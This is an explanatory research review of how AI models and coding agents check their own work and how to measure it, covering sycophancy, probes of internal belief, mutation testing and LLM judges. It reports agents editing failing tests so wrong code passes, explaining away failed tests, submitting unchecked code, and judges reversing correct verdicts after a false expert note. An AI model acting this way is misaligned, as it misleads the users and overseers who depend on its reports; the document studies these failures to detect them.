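In an experiment with GPT-4o, running code didn't remove the influence of a wrong answer suggested by the user. The model worked on 500 multiple-choice mathematics problems, either by reasoning in text or by writing and running Python, with and without the suggestion.

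| Method | Accuracy without a suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 88.2% | 83.0% |
| Writing and running Python | 95.8% | 90.7% |

Python made the model more accurate, but the suggestion lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points with or without Python. With Python, the suggestion more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 4.2% to 9.3%.

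When GPT-4o followed a suggestion despite using Python, its code was usually right or mostly right, and it misread or ignored the output. One problem asks for the probability of including at least two of the three best geography students when choosing four students at random from a class of 28. There are 20,475 possible groups, so the answer is

(3 × 300 + 25) / 20,475 = 925 / 20,475 = 37/819 ≈ 0.0452

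The model's program returned 0.0452, but the model converted this into the suggested answer, 51/3448, which is about 0.0148. Dividing 51 by 3448 would have exposed the mistake.

Less often, the program was wrong. In another problem, three red and three blue lamps stand in a random order, and three random lamps are on. The task is to find the probability that the leftmost lamp is red and the leftmost lamp that is on is also red. The first condition alone has a probability of 1/2, so the answer must be lower, and it is 7/20. GPT-4o's program returned 1/2, the answer the user had suggested. The suggestion may have influenced the program, but the model could also have misunderstood the problem without it.

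GPT-4o is now old, but researchers have continued to study how models respond to answers suggested by users. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) adds a user's wrong answer to probability problems, in one version with a plausible justification that a model had produced. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) includes a case in which a model starts to reason correctly about a geology question, then mentions the user's personal connection to a tsunami and switches to the user's wrong answer.

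Coding agents can also defer to users when they edit code. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes agents that keep changing code when no change is warranted, though each edit may look plausible. To test the leap-year problem directly, researchers could give current agents the same coding task with and without a wrong expected result from the user. They could count how often the agents question the value, put it into a test, or change correct code to match it.

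## What a model's internal signals show about its belief in an answer

Researchers often can't tell from a transcript whether an agent that kept wrong code believed the code was right. If they run an open model themselves, they can also examine the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes. Most experiments that use these numbers involve trivia questions, and only a few involve code.

### Reading a belief and changing it

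A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. Researchers collect the hidden states that follow many right and many wrong answers, then fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. A formula turns the sum into a probability:

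probability of "right" = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

With three numbers instead of 4,096, a hidden state might be (0.5, −1, 2) and the weights (1, 0.5, 0.4). The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the model might not use it. Steering tests whether it does. Researchers subtract the average hidden state after wrong answers from the average after right ones, then add a multiple of the difference to the hidden state, or subtract it, while the model runs. In the example, subtracting (1, 0, 1) lowers the sum to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35. If the model then treats its answer as wrong, changing the hidden state in that direction affects its behaviour.

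### Wrong answers that models rarely take back

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) used both methods to study retraction, which means admitting, unprompted, that the answer just given is wrong. The researchers needed mistakes that a model could in principle recognise, so they chose questions that often produce them, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it. Then they put the answer back in the model's turn and let the model continue writing.

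Three models with seven or eight billion parameters retracted 11% to 26% of these wrong answers. On a second set of questions, which ask for a child of a named parent, they retracted 1.5% to 15%. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% on the first set.

The models knew enough to reject these answers, so they might have recognised the mistakes without retracting them, or they might have believed the answers were right at that moment. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained probes on unrelated trivia and science questions. On the new questions, the probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Two ordinary measures of uncertainty, the model's probabilities and the agreement among its repeated answers, predicted retraction hardly better than chance.

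Yang and Jia conclude that a model's belief while answering can differ from the answer it gives when asked separately. A plausible reason is that the model doesn't retrieve Clinton's birthplace until it is needed. A model that stops after the name would then not retrieve the birthplace, and Llama 3.1 8B stopped there 74% of the time.

### What steering and training changed

These counts for Llama 3.1 8B on the first set of questions follow from the published rates:

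| Condition | Wrong answers retracted, of 601 | Right answers retracted, of 601 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 155 (26%) | 17 (3%) |
| Steered toward "wrong" | 557 (93%) | 523 (87%) |
| Steered toward "right" | 4 (1%) | 0 |
| The word "is" added after the answer | 345 (57%) | 73 (12%) |
| Fine-tuned to judge its answers | 508 (85%) | 142 (24%) |

Steering the model toward "wrong" made it add details about the person it had named, such as a birthplace or profession, and almost never stop right after the name. Steering also made it retract more answers, which shows that the direction controls retraction. But it retracted nearly as many right answers as wrong ones, so steering did not help it find its mistakes.

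Adding the word "is" after the answer was much more selective. It only kept the model from stopping, but it more than doubled how often the model retracted wrong answers. It didn't help on the questions about parents, so continuing to write is useful only if the model then retrieves the relevant fact.

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned the model on similar questions to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". This separated right from wrong answers best. The original probes also predicted correctness better in the fine-tuned model, which suggests that its beliefs had become more accurate and that it hadn't just learned to retract more. But the test questions were the same type as the training questions, so it's unclear how far the improvement extends.

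Steering also had some effect in mathematics. Another model marked the first wrong token in 188 wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers steered around that point. Steering toward "wrong" led to a correct final answer in 38% of cases, compared with 18% for steering toward "right", so part of the gain probably came simply from disturbing the calculation, whatever the direction. An agent would first have to find the mistake, which is usually the hard part.

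Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because these already retract answers often. The low retraction rates in their study are therefore weak evidence about current coding agents, which mostly use reasoning models.

### Does the probe measure belief?

A probe trained to recognise right answers may instead detect answers that the model considers right, because the two usually coincide. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, distinguished these possibilities by collecting right answers that a model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe should score the first group higher if it detects correctness and the second group higher if it detects the model's judgement.

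Lu built such probes from mathematics problems and tested them on questions about films, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the wrong answers that the model endorsed scored higher. This supports reading the probes as measures of belief, at least when researchers apply them to a new subject. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

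Other results seem to contradict Lu's. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes identified wrong answers on a set of common misconceptions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94, while measures based on the model's output scored 0.44 to 0.64. If the probes had detected only belief, they should have failed there too. But their training used correctness labels, so they may have learned to recognize misconceptions. On ordinary questions, the gap between probes and output nearly disappeared.

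### A verdict that forms before the check

A self-check usually begins after the answer is complete, but the model may already have evaluated it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. In a new prompt, it saw its answer, judged whether it was correct, and answered again.

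Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its first answers were right, it would approve about 740 right answers and 167 wrong ones out of 1,000. About 82% of approved answers were therefore right, compared with 75.5% of all first answers. Rejection was more informative, because about 84% of rejected answers were wrong. Accuracy rose to 79.2% with the second answers.

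The researchers then tried to predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject. The probabilities of the answer's tokens did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, while stated confidence reached 0.74. A linear probe on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer reached 0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis. That state depends only on the text up to that point, not on the later instruction to check, so Gemma's verdict was largely predictable before the check began.

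To test whether the model used this signal, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the inputs for the answer's tokens with averages. Gemma could then hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in a single layer, recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Removing that state from an intact prompt did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information. A probe could also predict the verdict from the states at some later positions, but restoring those states had no effect, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

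The probe also weakly predicted which revisions would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe had an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence and the other visible signals predicted success no better than chance.

Improving such checks may not require access to the network's internals. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that most of the apparent hidden knowledge in verification tasks is already in the model's output probabilities, but the threshold for "yes" is in the wrong place. A model that approves too much might therefore do better if the harness accepted a "yes" only when the model gave it a very high probability.

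These checks give the model no new evidence. When an agent runs a test, the result enters the prompt after the early verdict has formed, and the Gemma experiment doesn't show how much that result would change the verdict.

### Checking against a number in the prompt

In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with three billion parameters on this game by rewarding correct answers in the required format. The trained model wrote out one attempt after another and marked each as working or not, so the researchers knew where in its output to examine its checking.

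Just before the model gave its verdict, a linear probe could predict from most layers whether the model had found a solution, usually with over 90% accuracy. Steering the model along the probe's direction could make it claim a solution when it had none, or reject a solution it had found.

The researchers then looked for the source of the signal among the model's 576 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model reached a correct solution, 33 heads each directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Turning off three of these disabled the check in nearly all of 300 test cases. In those cases, the model reached the target but marked the attempt as a failure and kept searching.

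A larger reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, was harder to disrupt. Even with 351 attention heads turned off, it often labeled a correct solution wrong and then reversed that judgment. Its checking evidently involves more than these heads.

In Countdown, the user states the target number, and the attention heads only compare a result with it. They don't help a model work out the expected result of a test, which is where many self-checks go wrong. Turning the heads off also made the model reject correct work, whereas an agent that keeps wrong code is accepting incorrect work.

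### Mistakes that a model repeats every time

A model can also check an answer by answering the same question several times and looking for disagreement. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the errors this check misses. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama models compared, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

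These are the AUROC ranges for detecting each type of error, across four models and two sets of questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on the same model and a second one | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The probes here were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. For the last method, the second model read the first model's answer, and a probe on its hidden state gave another score. The researchers combined the scores as

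combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

and chose λ on separate validation questions. For self-consistent errors, the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. Even a smaller one could help. On one set of science questions, a probe on a Llama model with three billion parameters was slightly worse than the probe on the original Qwen model (0.81 and 0.83), but together they reached 0.85.

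A second model helps because its mistakes are often different. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model may help less with code, since the agents that wrote the missile program often failed on the same inputs.

### Probes on code often detect hard problems

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, judge their own programs with a single word. The models' verdicts were right 57% to 74% of the time, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, compared with 50% for guessing.

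A linear probe partly predicted whether these verdicts were right. On the competition problems it was trained for, it reached an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.83 for gpt-oss. On practical programming tasks, both fell to 0.48, which is no better than chance. A probe used to decide when to trust an agent's self-assessment could therefore fail when the agent gets a different kind of work.

Probes for whether the program itself was correct transferred better, but for Qwen3-Coder this was because the probe had mostly learned which problems the model tends to fail. A probe that read the hidden state before the model had written any code scored 0.89, the same as one that read it after the model had seen the finished program. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, the second probe's score fell to 0.55. For gpt-oss, the same-problem score was 0.77, so its hidden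 states contained information about the particular program, though much of this advantage disappeared when the programming language changed.

The closest evidence on working agents comes from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). The researchers recorded 22,714 runs in which two open models edited real software projects. Linear probes on the models' hidden states predicted whether the current code would pass the benchmark's tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and predicted the outcome of edits about 25 steps ahead better than chance. The agents had often run tests, so the hidden states may partly reflect test results they had already read and the difficulty of the task. Silva and colleagues note that they did not test whether the agents used this information to choose their actions.

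### Belief and motive

Suppose an agent's test fails and the agent writes that the test must be flawed. If a reliable probe indicated that the model believed at that moment that its code was wrong, the excuse would look insincere. If the probe indicated that the model believed its code was right, the excuse could still be a rationalisation, because a firm belief may have led the model to look for a reason to dismiss the test.

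To detect motivated reasoning, researchers need to know whether the model would have answered differently without the suspected motive. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested this by asking three small models each multiple-choice question with and without a hint at one option. If a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, they labelled its reasoning motivated. The strongest hint was an earlier answer placed in the model's own turn, which the model then had to explain.

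They then trained non-linear probes on these labels, using only cases in which the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Probes applied to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning separated motivated answers from those the model would have given anyway better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full text. Probes applied to the hidden state before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5 nano.

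A similar experiment could show coding agents the same failed test with and without their earlier commitment to the code. An excuse that appeared only with the commitment would count as motivated. None of the experiments here recorded a model's hidden states while it dismissed a failed test, so they can't show whether coding agents believe their code is right when they do this.

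## How to detect a check that could only confirm

Most people who use a coding agent can't probe the model's hidden states, but they can rerun the agent, its programs and its tests. They can learn more this way than from the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, which measures only whether a model tries cases that go against its guess. The most direct way to expose a self-confirming check is to change something that should change the verdict, then see whether the verdict changes.

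### Would the conclusion change if the evidence did?

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tried this on agents that analyse biological data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets that record how active each gene is in individual cells. One question asks which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1.

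The researchers edited the data for each question in three ways. A harmless edit shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the labels. A withdrawal removed the evidence for the answer, here by deleting PECAM1. A reversal made the data support a different option, here by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7. To confirm that each edit had worked, they recomputed a statistic chosen in advance, here a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. They also rewrote every file in a standard format, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name inside a compressed file.

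All 16 runs on this question gave the right answer with the original data and after the harmless edit. They differed after the other two edits:

| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by Claude Haiku 4.5 | PECAM1, with a statement that the data can't decide | PAX7 |
| 2 by GPT-5.6 Terra | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| 11 others, including all those by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

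Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing and still chose it as "the only option left".

Zhang and Li measure invariance, the share of answers that stay the same after a harmless edit, and responsiveness, the share that change as they should after the other two edits. Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts an answer only if it meets three conditions. The answer must be right on the original data. After the withdrawal, the agent must change it or say that the data are inconclusive. After the reversal, the agent must switch to the option that the data now support. Only the three Haiku runs met all three conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy on this question was 3/16, or about 19%.

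Across all 18 questions, the three Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Chance explains little of the gap, because answers stayed the same after a harmless edit as often as they did after a rerun (98%).

After a withdrawal, the agents stated in 35% of runs that the data couldn't determine the answer, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. This was partly because the format required them to pick an option, so reporting the problem and then making a sensible guess was about the best they could do. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the credit agents received for the original answer after a withdrawal fell by more than half.

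Reversals are harder to excuse, since the data then support one of the listed options. The agents followed them in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the runs that kept it never mentioned a conflict with textbook knowledge, which might well have given a biologist reason to distrust the file. The agents could read the data. When the researchers replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed a reversal rose from 58% to 93%.

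A transcript of a single run can't replace this kind of test, because two agents that produce the same messages on the original data could still behave differently on other data.

The same approach should work for coding agents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes it as freezing a run at one step, changing what the agent has seen, and letting the run continue. In an experiment it cites, identical wrong claims were moved between the model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory. This changed the rate at which the model explicitly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points.

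For the leap-year function, a researcher could pause the run just after the test for 1900 fails and make three copies. The researcher renames the test file in the first, stops the test from running in the second, and makes it pass in the third. If the agent submits the same code with the same confidence in every copy, the test had no influence on its conclusion. The researcher has to edit the files as well as the message reporting the result, because an agent that reruns the test would otherwise see the original result. Each copy also has to be run several times, since agents vary even when nothing has changed.

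### Would the test reject a wrong program?

Changing the program is usually easier than changing the evidence. In mutation testing, a tester deliberately puts small faults into a program and runs the tests on each faulty version. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) calls each altered program a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if their results differ from those on the original program, and otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

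Suppose the leap-year function is correct and the agent has tested it on 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. Four mutants give this picture:

| Fault | With the four tests | After adding 1900, 2000 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports an ordinary year | Killed by 2020 | Killed |
| Has no rule for centuries | Survives | Killed by 1900 |
| Has no exception for years divisible by 400 | Survives | Killed by 2000 |
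| Checks divisibility by two instead of four | Survives | Killed by 2022 |

The score rises from 25% to 100%. Coverage, a simpler measure, is the share of the code that the tests run. It would not have revealed the problem, because a single test runs all of a one-line function. *Who Verifies the Builder?* notes that detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults.

Mutation testing treats the current program as correct, which is a serious weakness when an assistant checks its own work. For example, a function should count the numbers "at most" 7 in the list 3, 5, 7, 7, 9, but it counts those less than 7, and its test wrongly expects 2. One natural mutant changes "less than" to "at most", which corrects the program, so it returns 4. The test fails on this mutant and so kills it, which raises the mutation score. A test based on the same misreading as the program can therefore get a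 high score.

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists further limits. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. This happens, for instance, when the fault changes "the remainder is 0" to "the remainder is less than 1". Mutants also overlap, so killing ten may be no harder than killing one.

The choice of faults also matters. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, showed a language model the task, a correct solution and the existing tests, then told it to write a faulty program that would pass those tests. On two sets of short Python problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the programs it wrote passed the existing tests but failed more thorough ones. Each such program is a wrong answer that the existing tests would have approved, so this method comes very close to testing whether a check could only confirm.

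The tests that current agents write miss many faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write tests from detailed specifications. In one comparison, letting the agent run the correct program raised the mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. A correct program supplies the right expected results, so the agent's main difficulty there was probably choosing inputs that expose the faults. Some agents wrote their own mutants without being told to, and Anthropic's Opus, which did this most often, had a strong mutation score.

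Hamdi and colleagues avoided the problem of a faulty standard by starting from programs they knew to be right. In their finite element study, a test succeeds only if it accepts the reference program and rejects every faulty program assigned to it. A test that always passes therefore earns nothing, and neither does one that always fails. Joint test success is the share of a model's tests that succeed, averaged over attempts and tasks. These are some of the scores:

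| Model | Correct code | Joint test success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code for the plate-bending task in all five attempts when given all the helper functions, but none of its tests for that task succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote much weaker code but better tests.

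The score doesn't show whether a test was too strict or too lenient. The models also wrote these tests separately, without running anything, and faced a fixed set of faulty programs. So joint test success measures how well a model writes tests that tell correct programs from faulty ones, which may differ from how well it finds mistakes in its own code.

### Was the test altered after it failed?

A good test helps only if it survives until the end of the run. The harness can keep a record of changed tests with a simple procedure:

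1. At every test run, save the program, the tests, any settings that affect them, and the result.
2. Flag each failure followed by a pass if the tests changed in between and the program didn't.
3. Compare the change with the task description, to see whether the old or the new expectation is right.

Suppose the task is to return the number of days in February under the Gregorian calendar, and to accept the year as a number or as text. The harness saves three runs:

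| Run | Program | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First version | Crashes on the text "2023"; returns 29 for 1900, but the test expects 28 |
| 2 | B | First version | Returns 29 for 1900, but the test expects 28 |
| 3 | B | Second version | All pass |

Between runs 1 and 2, the agent changed the program and fixed the crash, so there is nothing to flag. Between runs 2 and 3, it changed only the tests. Comparing the two versions of the tests shows that it changed the expected number of days in February 1900 from 28 to 29. The old value was right, so the agent made a correct test wrong and left the bug in place. The same edit would have been correct if the task had been to reproduce an old spreadsheet that counts 1900 as a leap year.

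Correct repairs like that one will cause many of the false alarms. A missing package or a misspelled file name in the test produces the same pattern. So does a flaky test, which passes or fails at random, for example because it depends on timing. Rerunning the old test a few times on the same program identifies a flaky test. A false alarm may also occur because the user changed the requirement halfway through.

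The flag also misses cases where an agent changes an irrelevant line of the program in the same step as the test. Running every earlier test on the final program can catch these cases. In the example, the first version of the test still fails for 1900, whatever else the agent has changed. Rerunning also restores tests that the agent deleted. It can't restore checks that only printed a value, because they had no expected result to save, and it won't catch an agent that left the failing test alone and explained the failure away.

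The saved copies can also be compared with the submitted program. If it matches none of the tested versions, the agent changed it after its last test. This comparison would catch the unverified changes that Hamdi and colleagues found mostly in SimpleAgent, which never checked that the agent submitted the code it had run.

### Did the model state its prediction beforehand?

It is easiest to explain away a result after seeing it. If the model has to record its prediction before running the check, a reader can at least see when the result contradicts that prediction.

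*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained open models to write a short "belief state" before every action. It contains a one-sentence summary of what the agent has established, a prediction of whether the next check will pass and whether the command will finish cleanly, and a decision to trust that prediction or abstain. The harness then runs the command, and a fixed program compares the outcome with the prediction.

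In training, a correct trusted prediction earns a reward of α and a wrong one costs γ, where

γ = α × q / (1 − q)

and q is the accuracy the researchers aim for. With illustrative values of α = 1 and q = 0.75, a wrong prediction costs 3. A model that is right 80% of the time then gains 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average by trusting its prediction, but one that is right 70% of the time loses 0.2. Abstaining has a fixed cost, so a model can't escape the scoring for free by never committing itself.

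During training, a 32-billion-parameter model's predictions went from 44% to 69% correct on checks with a clear result. The trained model resolved 57.2% of 500 real software issues, compared with 51.0% for a matched model that made no predictions and 54.2% for one that made predictions but was trained without the step-by-step rewards. About half of the gain came from those rewards, and the rest came from writing predictions and learning from their outcomes.

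In one published case, a model explained away an error that its fix had caused. A Python library for sending web requests crashed during a file upload if the name of the request method was a Unicode string. The matched model converted the name to bytes. When this raised an error in Python 3, the model dismissed the error as outside the issue and submitted its fix. The model trained with predictions had noted beforehand that bytes were needed only in Python 2, and it used an existing helper function that chooses the right type. Ge and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their method and did not measure how often either model dismissed a contrary result.

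A harness could ask the agent to forecast a test's result twice, once assuming the code is right and once assuming it has a particular mistake. If the forecasts are the same, the test can't reveal that mistake. For example, a leap-year function gives the same answer for 2023 with or without the century rule, so it takes a year like 1900 to show whether the rule is missing. A single forecast isn't enough, because an agent that tests only ordinary years and predicts a pass each time will always be right. Even with two forecasts, the agent would still have to think of the mistake, which is often the difficulty.

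### Does the starting belief predict the change?

Over many tasks, confidence should not drift in a direction that anyone could have predicted from where it started. *Martingale Score* turns this principle into a number. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, reads each piece of reasoning and rates the belief it expresses from 0 to 1, first at the start and again later. The researchers then fit a straight line to the results:

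change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The score is M, the slope of the change in belief against the starting belief. Suppose four beliefs start at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and change by −6, −2, +2 and +6 percentage points. The change rises by 4 points for every 20 points in the starting belief, so M is 0.2 and the reasoning pushes beliefs toward the extremes. If the changes are instead +5, −5, −5 and +5 points, M is 0. M can be zero even when beliefs change a lot, as long as the starting belief doesn't predict the direction of the change.

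The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for contested opinions from an online debating forum. At a score of 0.1, beliefs that start at 10% and 90% move apart by an average of 8 percentage points with each reasoning step. Instructions to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 without instructions to 0.072. Random errors in rating the starting belief would push the score below zero, so they can't explain the positive results.

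The study used old models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and tested only how they responded to their own reasoning. A researcher could apply the idea to self-checks by recording an agent's confidence before and after it runs its tests.

The slope would not be enough, however. An agent whose tests always end in a pass may gain the same amount of confidence on every task, which leaves M at zero and shows up only in the constant. In the example from the beginning, confidence starts at 0.8, then rises to 72/78 after a pass and falls to 8/22 after a failure. Honest testing leaves the average where it was:

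0.78 × (72/78) + 0.22 × (8/22) = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80

An agent that edits every failing test and treats the result as an ordinary pass ends with a confidence of 0.92 every time. An average rise of 12 points is therefore a warning sign, although an agent that started out too cautious would also show a rise. Comparing the agent's final confidence with how often its code is right would distinguish the two cases.

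### Can another model judge the record fairly?

Reruns and snapshots don't show why an agent accepted a result, so someone has to read the trajectory. This is slow, and researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Hamdi and colleagues first read more than 20 failed runs themselves and wrote a codebook with a definition, examples and labelling rules for each kind of faulty check. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then independently labelled all 249 wrong submissions. They chose identical sets of labels in only 104 cases. GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145 after reading the evidence and the three models' reasons, with instructions not to go by majority vote.

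Agreement on individual labels was better than this suggests. The researchers measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges applied the test accommodation label in 10.0% of their judgements. Two judges who applied it at random at that rate would agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time, so the reported kappa of 0.718 corresponds to about 95% observed agreement. The judges still disagreed on roughly 19 runs, which is a lot for a category with 30 final cases. An average judge would have found about 25. Agreement was highest (0.880) on whether the agent changed code after its last test, which is a matter of fact, and lowest (0.551) on whether assertions were too loose.

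These judges also had help that a reviewer of everyday work lacks. They saw the reference program and knew that the submission was wrong.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a single false sentence can overturn an agent judge's verdict, even though the judge can run code and inspect files itself. Four models judged whether other agents had completed their tasks, then judged again with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. The note reversed up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, as the task required, and still marked the run as a failure.

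A separate group of models compared each reversed verdict with the same judge's run without the note, and sorted the reversals into three types:

- In over-trust, the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note.
- In hallucination, it invents evidence or a requirement that supports the note.
- In under-investigation, it stops at the first sign that the note is right.

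Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by the larger Claude Opus judge. Both models changed their verdicts slightly more often in longer investigations, so telling such a judge to investigate further may not help.

Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the opinion came from someone else, so it also resembles models' tendency to give in to users. In either case, the judge had the decisive evidence and reached a verdict that contradicted it.

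A one-line instruction to distrust earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. It also reduced helpful reversals, in which the note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Whether the instruction helps overall depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right in 80 of 100 cases and sees a contrary note in every case, the instruction raises the number of correct verdicts from about 72 to 78. If the judge is usually wrong, the instruction would reduce the number of correct verdicts.

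An answer key can mislead a judge in the same way. Zhang and Li gave model judges the original key without telling them that the data had been reversed. The judges scored an agent that followed the reversed data above one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. When the researchers told the judges that matching the key was not enough, the rate rose to 83% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

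A coding agent's record often ends with a similar cue, the agent's own statement that all tests pass. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, a note in the middle of the record, presented as an assistant message, had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. A reviewer can measure this influence by giving the judge the record with and without the closing statement. If the verdict changes, the judge relied on the agent's claim.

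## How to make checks independent and results binding

Finding a self-confirming check after a run is useful, but by then the agent has delivered the wrong code. A developer can also make such checks harder to produce by having a second agent write the tests and by not letting the agent that wrote the code decide whether to submit it. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in an exploratory part of their finite element study.

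### A tester that cannot see the code

The two models worked as a coder and a tester, with separate conversations and the same task description. The coder could run its program at most three times before it had to hand over a version. The tester received that version in compiled form, so it could call the function but not read the source code. It wrote tests from the task description, ran them, and sent the coder comments with the names of the failing tests. The harness kept the tests and reran them on every new version. Only the tester could approve a submission, and only if all its tests passed.

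With this arrangement, the coder can't edit a failing test or submit despite it. The tester can't copy an expected result from the source code, but it could still copy it from the program's output, and it may rewrite or delete its own tests.

In one recorded run, Fable had to write a program that calculates how a rubber-like material deforms, without any ready-made helper functions, and Astra tested it:

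1. Fable compared its first version with an exact solution for a uniform deformation. The largest difference was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible. Astra tried other loads and other meshes (the grids of small elements that represent the material), and 7 of its 15 tests failed.
2. Fable corrected the tangent, a matrix of derivatives that guides the program toward a solution. Four of the 15 tests still failed.
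3. Astra added a test that moves every point on the boundary by the same distance. The whole piece should then move without deforming, but a point inside it ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the functions that interpolate between mesh points, and corrected it.

The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had written by then and matched the reference program. Astra hadn't removed any tests. Fable's own check was independent too, since its expected result came from an exact solution, but it covered only one kind of deformation. In this run, the tester's main contribution may have been better coverage.

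These are the scores over 85 runs per row, five for each of the 17 tasks:

| Set-up | Correct | All three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, one response | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Fable alone, one response | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 92.9% | 88.8% |

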